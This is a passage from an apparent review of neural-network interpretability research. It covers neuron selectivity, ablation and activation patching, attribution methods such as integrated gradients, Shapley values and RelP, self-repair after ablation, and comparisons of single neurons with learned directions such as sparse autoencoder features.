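A unit can have high kurtosis without having a single meaning. A quantity that is 1 on 0.1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 995, whether the inputs in that 0.1% all contain JavaScript or half of them are recipes. For image models, Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron had a single visual feature in common. This tests for a single meaning more directly, but only at the top of the neuron's range. All three measures show the gap widening with size, and because they have different weaknesses, together they are more convincing evidence of the trend than any one of them would be.

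Dravid and colleagues took a Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responded to JavaScript and used its average activation to select JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer, chosen by the same rule, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. GPT-2 learned JavaScript almost as well from the functions selected with the Rosetta neuron as from correctly labelled ones. These results are strong evidence that an observer can use the neuron's activation to identify JavaScript, but the experiment did not test whether Pythia itself uses the neuron when it processes or generates JavaScript.

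Dravid and colleagues tested whether a model uses its Rosetta neurons by deleting them. They matched Pythia-160M with GPT-2 and found 2,672 Rosetta neurons in Pythia, 7.2% of its 36,864 MLP neurons. They set all of them to zero and measured perplexity, a score of prediction error on ordinary text (lower is better). As a control, they deleted five random samples of non-Rosetta neurons, each with the same number of neurons and the same distribution over layers. Deleting the Rosetta neurons sharply worsened perplexity, and they conclude that these neurons are disproportionately important to the model.

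This seems to reverse the finding of Morcos and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. Dravid and colleagues deleted thousands of neurons together from a language model, while Morcos and colleagues studied selectivity for image classes. Dravid and colleagues also chose the neurons because they recur, not because they are selective, and matched the controls to them only by layer. Rosetta neurons might have larger activations or outgoing weights than the controls, in which case setting them to zero would do more damage regardless of their selectivity. Wilam found that activation size had this effect in the code model. The test also used one of the smaller models, while the difference in selectivity is greatest in large ones.

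A direct test would delete selective and unselective units with the same typical activation and outgoing weights, then measure the damage both on the concept that activates each unit and on everything else. Without such a test, a unit's selectivity is better evidence of which inputs its deletion might affect than of how large the effect will be. A highly selective unit can contribute little on inputs that leave it inactive, so any damage from deleting it should fall mainly on the inputs that activate it. The amount of damage depends on how later layers use its activation and whether other units supply the same information.

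## Can the causal effect of one neuron be measured on its own?

When we remove a neuron from a network, the change in the output also depends on the other neurons. In a large model, this change is usually tiny and may be smaller than the computer's rounding error.

### Ablation, patching and gradients

Let *y* be an output such as the agreement score, *a* a unit's activation on some input, and *a*′ a replacement value. The usual methods all estimate

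effect = *y*(*a*) − *y*(*a*′).

They differ in the choice of *a*′ and in whether they measure *y*(*a*′) or approximate it.

Ablation sets *a*′ to zero or the unit's average, which assumes that this value represents the unit's absence. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a case of the problem described earlier, in which later layers rely on a constant activation. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct option's score margin over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their activations from other questions had almost no effect, because those activations were nearly the same on every question. Yavuz found no sign that the neurons carried information about particular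 capitals.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how far zero lies from a neuron's normal activations. They use pairs of statements that differ only in truth value, and place interventions on a scale where +1 is the neuron's activation on the statement being tested and −1 is its activation on the other statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, zero lies at −2, so zero ablation makes the neuron signal "false" more strongly than the false statement does. For the false statement, zero lies at +2, so the same ablation exaggerates the correct signal.

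In activation patching, *a*′ is the unit's activation on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the method as three runs of the model. To patch a unit in the agreement task, we run the model on "The keys to the cabinet", run it on "The key to the cabinet", and then repeat the first run with the unit's activation copied from the second. If the preference for "are" falls, the unit carried information about number that the model used. This inference assumes that the two sentences differ only in the property of interest. The patched run also mixes one activation from a singular sentence with others from a plural one, a combination the network might never produce on its own.

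Gradient attribution, introduced earlier for *a*′ = 0, avoids the extra run by assuming that the output changes along a straight line:

effect ≈ (*a* − *a*′) × ∂*y*/∂*a*.

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every neuron at once. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues used its absolute value, with *a*′ = 0, to search Llama-3.1-8B for influential neurons over ten million prompts. As a check, they looked for arithmetic neurons that other researchers had identified by a different method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in the relevant layer included 61% to 93% of these known neurons, depending on the task.

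The straight-line assumption fails when the output levels off. Integrated gradients, which Melander and colleagues used, handle this by averaging the derivative between a baseline **a′** and the actual activations **a**. The score of unit *i* is

IGᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*y*/∂*a*ᵢ d*t*, with the derivative taken at **a′** + *t*(**a** − **a′**).

These scores have a property called completeness:

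Σ IGᵢ = *y*(**a**) − *y*(**a′**).

This follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the sum over units of each derivative times (*a*ᵢ − *a*′ᵢ) is the rate at which *y* changes with *t*, and integrating that rate gives the total change. If *y* = *a* × *b* and both activations go from 0 to 1, the derivative for *a* is *b*, which equals *t*. Integrating *t* from 0 to 1 gives ½, and the same holds for *b*, so the total is 1. The plain gradient at the end of the path gives each unit 1, which adds up to twice the actual change.

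Integrated gradients require a meaningful baseline and an output without sudden jumps, and they use intermediate states that the network may never enter. Completeness guarantees only that the attributions add up to the total change in output from the baseline, so a neuron's attribution can differ from the effect of setting it to zero. In this example, the method assigns ½ to *a*, but setting *a* to zero lowers the output by 1.

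### Why single effects need not add up

Suppose the output is max(*a*, *b*), with *a* = *b* = 1. Setting just one unit to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The units are redundant, so their individual effects sum to 0 even though their joint effect is 1.

Now let the output be |*a* − *b*|, again with *a* = *b* = 1. The output is 0 because the units cancel. Removing either one raises the output by 1, but removing both has no effect.

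The measured effect of patching a unit can depend on whether the value is copied from the corrupted run into the clean one or the reverse. For example, suppose a network outputs max(*a*, *b*), and both units are 1 on a clean input and 0 on a corrupted one. Copying the corrupted value of *a* into the clean run changes nothing, but copying the clean value into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks with this pattern, in which patching any one carrier of a signal is enough to change the answer but no single carrier is necessary.

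Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the two directions of patching differ by an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. The term is zero if later layers respond linearly, and small if the two inputs produce similar activations. When they ranked attention heads using each direction, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the paired sentences differ in one word, but only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task about names. Agreement is thus an unusually favourable task for patching, at least for attention heads, since the comparison did not include neurons.

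### What Shapley values hide

One response is to measure a unit's effect with every possible set of other units present, then average the results. This gives the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies it to neurons. If *v*(*S*) is the output when only the units in set *S* are intact, the value of unit *i* among *n* units is

φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|),

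summed over all sets *S* that leave out *i*. The binomial coefficient C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) counts the sets of the same size, so every size has equal weight. With two units,

φₐ = ½[*v*(*a* alone) − *v*(neither)] + ½[*v*(both) − *v*(*b* alone)].

For max(*a*, *b*) this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½. For |*a* − *b*| it is ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0. Unit *b* gets the same values by symmetry. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values add up to the total change, but very different networks can have the same ones:

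| Output, with *a* = *b* = 1 | Change after removing one unit | Change after removing both | Shapley value of each unit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | 0 | −1 | ½ | −1 |
| (*a* + *b*)/2 | −½ | −1 | ½ | 0 |
| *a* × *b* | −1 | −1 | ½ | +1 |
| ∣*a* − *b*∣ | +1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A value of ½ could therefore belong to a unit with a perfect substitute, one that contributes independently, or one whose loss destroys the output. A value of 0 could belong to a unit connected to nothing or to one of two units whose effects cancel. The interaction in the last column, *v*(both) − *v*(*a* alone) − *v*(*b* alone) + *v*(neither), distinguishes these cases. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the units involved, so a unit's value doesn't show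 how much of it comes from interactions. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) is one of several proposals to report interactions separately.

Methods that satisfy completeness can still disagree. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.9 in max(*a*, *b*), integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assign 1 to *a* and 0 to *b*, because *a* is larger at every point on the path. The Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.45, because *b* alone would give an output of 0.9.

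Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since *n* units have 2ⁿ subsets. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but nobody can do this for a layer with thousands of neurons, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

### Effects below the measurement floor

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, asked which parts of a model one can delete without harming its reasoning. The study covers four models that write out their reasoning before answering, two distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two ordinary Qwen2.5 models, each with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The neuron experiments cover one model family, and Mishra gives neuron counts only for the smaller distilled model, which has 250,880 MLP neurons, or 8,960 per layer. Mishra measured the model's average prediction error on its own written reasoning about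 school mathematics problems.

Mishra removed neurons one at a time and in groups. To find the smallest effect the experiment could detect, Mishra applied a sham change about as large as a rounding error, which gave a floor of 0.0001 nats. The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024 nats, about a quarter of that floor.

Mishra also measured the effects on each half of the text separately and compared the two rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

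| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

For larger groups, the correlation stayed above 0.8. Mishra concluded that importance becomes reproducible at about 100 neurons, the size at which a group's effect also rises above the floor.

Mishra also removed 50 groups of 100 neurons, one group at a time, and compared each group's effect on the error with the sum of the effects of removing its neurons individually. Removing the group increased the error in 45 cases, but the sum was negative in all 50, as if removing a single neuron tended to reduce the error slightly. The group effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

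The single effects tended to point the same way, and the group effect pointed the other way. The output |*a* − *b*| behaves somewhat like this, since removing either term alone raises it but removing both does not. Mishra describes the result as cancellation, but the single effects can't mostly have cancelled one another, because their sum would then have been small.

Rounding could also explain the result. If rounding shifted every measurement by −0.00002 nats, the group measurement would include that shift once, but the sum of 100 single measurements would include it 100 times and be 0.002 nats too low. The experiment can't rule this out because the single effects were below the floor. Mishra ran the models in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so repeating the test with more precise arithmetic would help show whether rounding is the cause.

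### Why the threshold of 100 is not universal

Reproducibility would rise with group size even if each neuron had a fixed effect of its own. Suppose that single effects are independent with variance *s*², that they add up exactly, and that each measurement has noise of variance *e*². Then the expected correlation between halves for groups of *G* neurons is

*Gs*² / (*Gs*² + *e*²).

A correlation of 0.059 for single neurons implies that *s*²/*e*² is about 0.063, and the formula then predicts a correlation of 0.86 for groups of 100. Mishra measured 0.781. Most of the rise could therefore come from groups having larger effects relative to the noise, even if importance isn't fundamentally a property of groups. Reducing the noise, by using more text or more precise arithmetic, would lower the threshold group size below 100.

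The choice of outcome matters at least as much, because average loss can hide an effect on a few tokens, just as overall accuracy can hide a drop in accuracy on one class. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.5 nats on one token in 10,000 and leaves it unchanged on the rest, the average rises by 0.00005 nats, which is half of Mishra's floor.

Mishra's own data suggest that some neurons matter far more than the median neuron. Removing the 1% of neurons with the highest importance scores raised the error by 0.70 nats, while removing random groups of 1% to 10% raised it by 0.007 to 0.085 nats. If the 1% is taken across the whole model, it contains about 2,500 neurons with an average share of 0.00028 nats each, nearly three times the floor. For the reasons above, a neuron's share may not equal the effect of removing it alone. But the scores came from gradient attribution on individual neurons,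 and they identified a group whose removal was damaging. Their rank correlation with actual ablation was 0.65, which is well above chance, though Mishra considered it too low to trust the scores for single neurons.

The results are therefore good evidence that the *typical* neuron in a small reasoning model has no measurable effect of its own on average loss. They provide little evidence about the neurons with the largest effects, larger models, or outcomes chosen to match what a neuron does.

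### Removing a unit or removing its direction

A small effect can also mean that other units carry the same feature. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, tested this in a 125-million-parameter language model whose feed-forward layers contain units built as logical operations, such as "A and not B". One unit in the first layer separates frequent function words and punctuation from content words. Removing it changed the prediction error by less than 0.001 nats.

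Oskin then removed the feature's direction from the whole layer's output, and so from every unit that writes along it. This harmed the model's performance 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. For a unit that tracks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that the unit's firing is evidence that the model is using a feature, even though the unit is dispensable.

The comparison is between two directions, so it does not mean that removing the direction did 148 times as much damage as removing the unit. A random direction may carry very little of the layer's activity, so even a large multiple of its effect could be modest. A fairer control would be a random direction that carries as much activity as the tested direction. The architecture is also unusual, but the argument does not depend on it.

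Munigety (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026) found small but measurable effects for learned features in GPT-2 small. The model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Each feature responded to one name as the answer. The correct name started with a lead of about 3.7 over the other name. Removing a feature reduced that lead by an average of 0.67 on prompts about that feature's name and had little effect on other prompts. With fifteen features removed together, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly. However, each prompt lost only the features relevant to its own names, so this is weaker evidence of redundancy than if all fifteen features had supported the same answer.

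The effect also depended on wording. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the features still fired strongly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. An effect measured on one set of prompts may not hold for another, even if the unit responds strongly to both.

### Self-repair after ablation

Removing a unit may also change the output of other parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer of a language model made another layer compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so training with missing units can't explain it.

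Rushing and Nanda traced part of this effect to single neurons in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They ablated an attention head in Pythia-160M and, for each token, looked for the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most for the ablation. Most of these neurons lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. Suppose that a head adds 5 to the correct token's score and such a neuron subtracts 2. If the neuron subtracts only 0.5 once the head is gone, the score falls by 3.5 rather than 5, so the ablation understates the head's contribution.

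Later work has measured how much single ablations can miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of sentence about names in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified three main attention heads and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects. This redundancy resembles that of max(*a*, *b*), though it is less complete.

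Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every measurement of that component in the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it. They therefore measure each component's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then rank components by the increase. This ranking identified the known backups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. The method needs a list of the main components in advance, and they tested it on attention heads rather than neurons.

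Repair also depends on how much has been removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one after another, the backup response grew, while heads that normally suppress the copied word did so less and less, until almost no suppression remained. Ablating a head after nine others are gone therefore measures a different quantity than ablating it in the intact model.

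Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent self-repair isn't a reaction to damage at all. They varied the strength λ of the true-or-false signal in a few influential neurons and measured the contribution of later units to the model's verdict. Within the normal range it followed a straight line,

contribution = own part + γλ.

If the own part is 0 and γ is −1, the unit lowers the verdict's score by 1 in the intact model, where λ = 1. Cancelling the signal (λ = 0) removes this opposition, so the unit appears to compensate for the lost signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. The lines also predicted results at intermediate strengths not used to fit them.

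If this explanation is right, a researcher could find such units by making small changes to the model without deleting anything. A truly dormant backup would not show up that way. Ahmad and colleagues chose units connected to words for truth and falsity and studied mainly one task, so their result does not rule out dormant backups elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line.

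### Single neurons with large effects

Some single neurons do have large effects. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found one in layer 18 that accounts for 52.7% of the model's preference for the right verdict on true and false statements. They measured this by replacing the neuron's activation on one statement with its activation on the partner statement. Another neuron, discussed in the next section, switches answers about state capitals.

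*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example of a large effect confined to one placement, in a model that solves number puzzles by filling in cells. The experiment used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. Replacing the activation of the neuron or neurons linked to one cell with its average lowered the correct digit's raw score by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose by 0.66.

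These results don't contradict Mishra's, because the tasks are narrow, the output is a score for particular answers, and the researchers looked for influential neurons rather than typical ones.

However, patching can change a model's answer without having a large effect. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Copying in activations from a question about the hero made three small models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Across all models and questions, patching 12 neurons reversed the preference in 28 cases, and patching a single neuron was enough in eight of them. These counts depend on the size of the correct answer's original lead, since an effect slightly larger than 1 is enough to reverse a lead of 1.

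In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each reverse the preference. This was more common when the original lead was below 4 (13 of 15 cases) than when it was larger (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. So a neuron can be enough to change an answer without being the only one that could.

Shilov and colleagues found both redundant and critical neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. After "an", six neurons favour words that begin with a vowel. They measured the damage from removing neurons by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions don't change. Removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually gave almost zero. They then removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers to test the group by itself. Removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and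 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing the two most influential raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20.

In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The other neurons in those layers were already missing, so this shows that the neuron was critical to the isolated group. In the complete model, neurons outside the group might partly compensate for losing the neuron.

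## Are single neurons or learned combinations of neurons the better units to interpret?

Removing a hundred neurons together can have a clear effect on a network even when removing any one of them has none. A researcher can study such a group as one unit by giving each neuron a weight and adding up the weighted activations. This sum is the unit's activation, and the weights define a direction in activation space. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

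Most combinations of neurons are harder to interpret than single neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted the different visual concepts that matched single units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, then rotated the axes at random so that each new axis combined several units. The new axes matched 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations reduced the number less. But these combinations were random, and a method that searches for good ones might still find some that are easier to interpret than neurons.

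### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions by taking activations apart and putting them back together. If **x** is the list of activations in some part of a network, the encoder calculates

**f** = ReLU(**W**(**x** − **b**) + **c**).

The matrix **W** and the lists **b** and **c** are learned. The result, **f**, is usually several times longer than **x**, and each of its entries is the activation of one learned feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction **d** for each feature:

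**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total activation of the features, so that only a few are active on any one input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* features with the largest activations. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input.

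If superposition makes neurons respond to unrelated things, an SAE should help, because it can have more features than the network has dimensions. The network that stored five features in two dimensions arranged them as the corners of a pentagon, so each of its two coordinates responds to at least four of the features. An SAE can have a separate encoder direction for each corner. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the five directions give outputs of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the rest. A decoder direction of length 1.45 then restores the first feature's strength to 1.

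The penalty also helps with features that are rotated, as when two neurons hold *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. If *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, both neurons have an activation of 1. Describing this with one feature per neuron requires a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing along the diagonal requires only √2, about 1.41, so training favours the direction that corresponds to *p*.

### What people recognise in neurons and learned directions

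In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find learned directions easier to recognise than neurons. They recruited 481 participants online, of whom 392 met the inclusion criteria. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine contrasting images and two new images, and had to pick the new image that belonged with the first nine.

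The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, not from an SAE. This method approximates activations as sums of a few directions in which no entry is negative. For each of 80 neurons in an image classifier, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on them. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. The participants picked the right image this often:

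| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: original test | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: contrasting images from similar categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: same as II | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. They are also larger than they look, because guessing is right half the time. If participants recognised the pattern in a share *s* of trials and guessed in the others, their accuracy would be *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. In the second experiment, this gives *s* = 52% for neurons and 70% for learned directions.

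The second experiment was meant to remove a shortcut available to participants in the first. If the contrasting images all show monkeys, for example, a participant can rule out a new image of a monkey without seeing what the other nine images have in common. Colin and colleagues therefore looked for contrasting images from the same categories as the activating ones. When they inspected the trials by hand, they found that this only partly solved the problem.

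The choice of unit also affected how the networks compared. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when judged by learned directions, but the two did not differ significantly when judged by neurons. ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign of greater superposition. If so, comparing networks by their neurons alone would underrate the one that relies more on combinations.

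Colin and colleagues also used a gradient score to check that the directions affected the networks' outputs at least as much as the matching neurons did. However, the participants saw only strongly activating images and only one direction out of every ten. The researchers chose that direction because it was common among the images that most activated the matching neuron, so the other nine may be less coherent.

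Learned directions don't have to be sparse. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction at right angles to the earlier ones that captures the most remaining variation. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared these components with neurons in AlexNet. They showed 22 participants two rows of images for each unit, one ordered along the unit's direction and the other shuffled. Participants had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right. In every layer, they did better on average with components than with neurons.

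In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, Dey and colleagues needed 42 components to account for 80% of the variance in activations, compared with 2,782 neurons. They could not have needed more components than neurons, because the method chooses components to capture as much variance as possible. But the size of the gap shows that the neurons in this layer vary together a great deal. In most layers, removing the top components also reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons.

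The image rows may have favoured components because Dey and colleagues looked for image patches whose activations were closest to points along each direction. Real images seldom change one neuron's activation while leaving thousands of others unchanged, so the patches closest to a point on a neuron's axis may be poor examples of what activates that neuron. Principal components also can't undo superposition, because there are never more of them than neurons and they are always at right angles to one another. Together with the rotation test, the study suggests that AlexNet's neurons are easier to interpret than random directions but harder to interpret than well-chosen ones.

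In May 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared neurons and features using generated images. If *s*(*x*) is a unit's activation on image *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of *x* among natural images, they generate images with probability

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(β*s*(*x*)).

A larger β favours images that activate the unit more strongly, while *p*(*x*), which an image generator approximates, keeps the results realistic. Four images were generated for each of 100 neurons and 100 transcoder features of DINOv3, a vision model. GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each set of four images shared a concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.24 for neurons and 2.90 for features, and 28% of neurons and 74% of features scored above 2.5, the threshold for success.

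Zhou and colleagues call this a small pilot, and no person rated the neurons. In their main study, four people rated generated images of 100 features, and their averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57. Judges clearly use the scale differently, although this matters less when one judge rates both kinds of unit. The choice of features is a more serious concern. Zhou and colleagues chose the 100 in the main study from those with high activations, and GPT-5.4 gave those an average of 2.90 as well. If the pilot used the same 100, it compared preselected features with random neurons.

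### Faithfulness and completeness

These studies compare how easily an observer can recognise what a unit responds to. Another way to compare units is to count how many it takes to reproduce a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence, from "The parents are" to ones with a noun or a clause between subject and verb. For each kind, they selected circuits on 300 sentence pairs and tested them on 40 others.

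They judged a circuit by two numbers. Let *m*(all) be the average agreement score of the intact model, and *m*(none) the score when every candidate unit is at its average activation. Let *m*(circuit) be the score when only the units outside the circuit are at their averages, and *m*(rest) the score when only the circuit's own units are. Then

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)],

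completeness = [*m*(rest) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(all) − *m*(none)].

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it alone reproduces the intact model's score, and a completeness of 0, because the units outside it recover none of that score. (Integrated gradients have an unrelated property also called completeness.) If the intact model scores 3.5, the model with every unit at its average scores 0.5, the circuit scores 3.2 and the rest of the model scores 0.8, then the circuit's faithfulness is (3.2 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.9 and its completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.1.

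Researchers need both faithfulness and completeness because units can be redundant. If the output is max(*a*, *b*) with both units at 1, and replacing a unit sets it to 0, then *a* alone has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, because *b* produces the whole output without it.

### Why activations give smaller circuits than outputs

Earlier comparisons found that circuits made of SAE features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. According to Arora and colleagues, those comparisons mistakenly treated the outputs of each MLP block as its neurons. An MLP block in Llama first calculates the activations of its 14,336 neurons, each with its own nonlinear step. A matrix called the down-projection then turns these activations into 4,096 outputs, which the block adds to the residual stream.

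Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with the same performance. They hypothesize that the difference arises because the activations have a privileged basis and the outputs do not. When only one neuron is active, the down-projection multiplies its activation by 4,096 weights, which changes nearly every output. An experimenter selecting individual outputs would therefore need to keep almost all of them to preserve that one neuron's effect.

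With integrated gradients as the attribution method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Using RelP instead eliminated the remaining difference in size.

### The RelP rules

RelP calculates gradients in a version of the model where every nonlinear step has become linear. For each input, it runs the model normally, then treats some of the resulting values as constants:

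| Operation | Formula | Treated as constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | *x*ᵢ / √(ε + average of *x*²) | The square root |
| SiLU, the nonlinear function | *x* × σ(*x*) | σ(*x*) |
| Attention | Sum of attention weight × value | The attention weights |

Where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, RelP also halves the gradient. A unit's RelP score is its gradient attribution, (*a* − *a*′) × ∂*m*/∂*a*, calculated in the linear version. Here *a*′ is the unit's activation on the paired sentence with the other number.

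These rules fix two problems with ordinary gradients. SiLU's derivative is zero near *x* = −1.28, so a plain gradient gives *x* no credit for the output of −0.28. RelP holds σ(*x*) constant at 0.22 and credits *x* with −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, the entire output. Plain gradients also give the two factors of a product a total credit of twice its value, as in the earlier example of *a* × *b*, and halving the gradients corrects this.

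RelP needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients in this comparison needed ten. Its weakness is that it holds the attention weights constant, so it ignores a neuron's effect on which tokens an attention head attends to. But Arora and colleagues used the linear version of the model only to choose units. They measured faithfulness and completeness in the original model, where a poor choice of units would have led to worse scores.

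With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task. That is fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's MLP neurons, and the number of distinct neurons may be smaller still, because the method counts a neuron again at each word position where it matters. SAE circuits needed a similar number of features, even though the comparisons allowed them to include the reconstruction error as a separate unit.

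The result covers only the MLP blocks' contribution to agreement. The attention heads kept running when the experimenters replaced neurons' activations with their averages, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The comparison also depends on the SAEs used, which had eight features per input coordinate. Better SAEs might need fewer features. Still, the finding removes one argument for SAEs, at least on this task, because the neurons were equally sparse and required no extra training. It doesn't show whether anyone can interpret each of the 200 neurons.

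### The state-capitals circuit

Arora and colleagues examined the meaning of neurons using a task from Lindsey and colleagues, who had used transcoders on a different model. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question, their method found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next words. Arora and colleagues had excluded 12 other neurons by hand.

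A language model had already written a description of each neuron. Arora and colleagues read these and picked 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful. They sorted the neurons into six groups, which matched those Lindsey and colleagues had found: capitals (6 neurons), states (6), Dallas (2), Texas (2), saying a capital (4) and saying "Austin" (3).

They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer, as expected, for every group except the one for states. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

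Picking the neurons by hand weakens the claim that the neuron circuit is readable. The six groups don't explain the other 234 neurons that passed the threshold, which are 91% of the total. The selection also partly explains the match with the earlier groups. If each description had a 2% chance of fitting each of the six categories by accident, we would expect about 31 matches among 257 neurons. In a stricter test, someone would sort all the descriptions without knowing the categories, then do the same for neurons from an unrelated question.

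The interventions are better evidence, because choosing a neuron for its description doesn't guarantee that it affects the output. But choosing a separate multiplier for each group gives several chances to find the expected effect, and a multiplier of −4 takes a neuron well outside its normal behaviour. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that some neurons in the circuit have readable descriptions and effects that match them.

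The best evidence for a single neuron comes from a test on all 50 questions in the dataset. Arora and colleagues took neuron 8,079 in layer 23, which had the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group. Its description is the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 and tracked the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. On most questions, changing this neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The test used the same range of multipliers for every question, so it depends much less on picking favourable cases. The switch to the state also suggests that the model had computed the intermediate step.

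### Weaknesses of learned dictionaries

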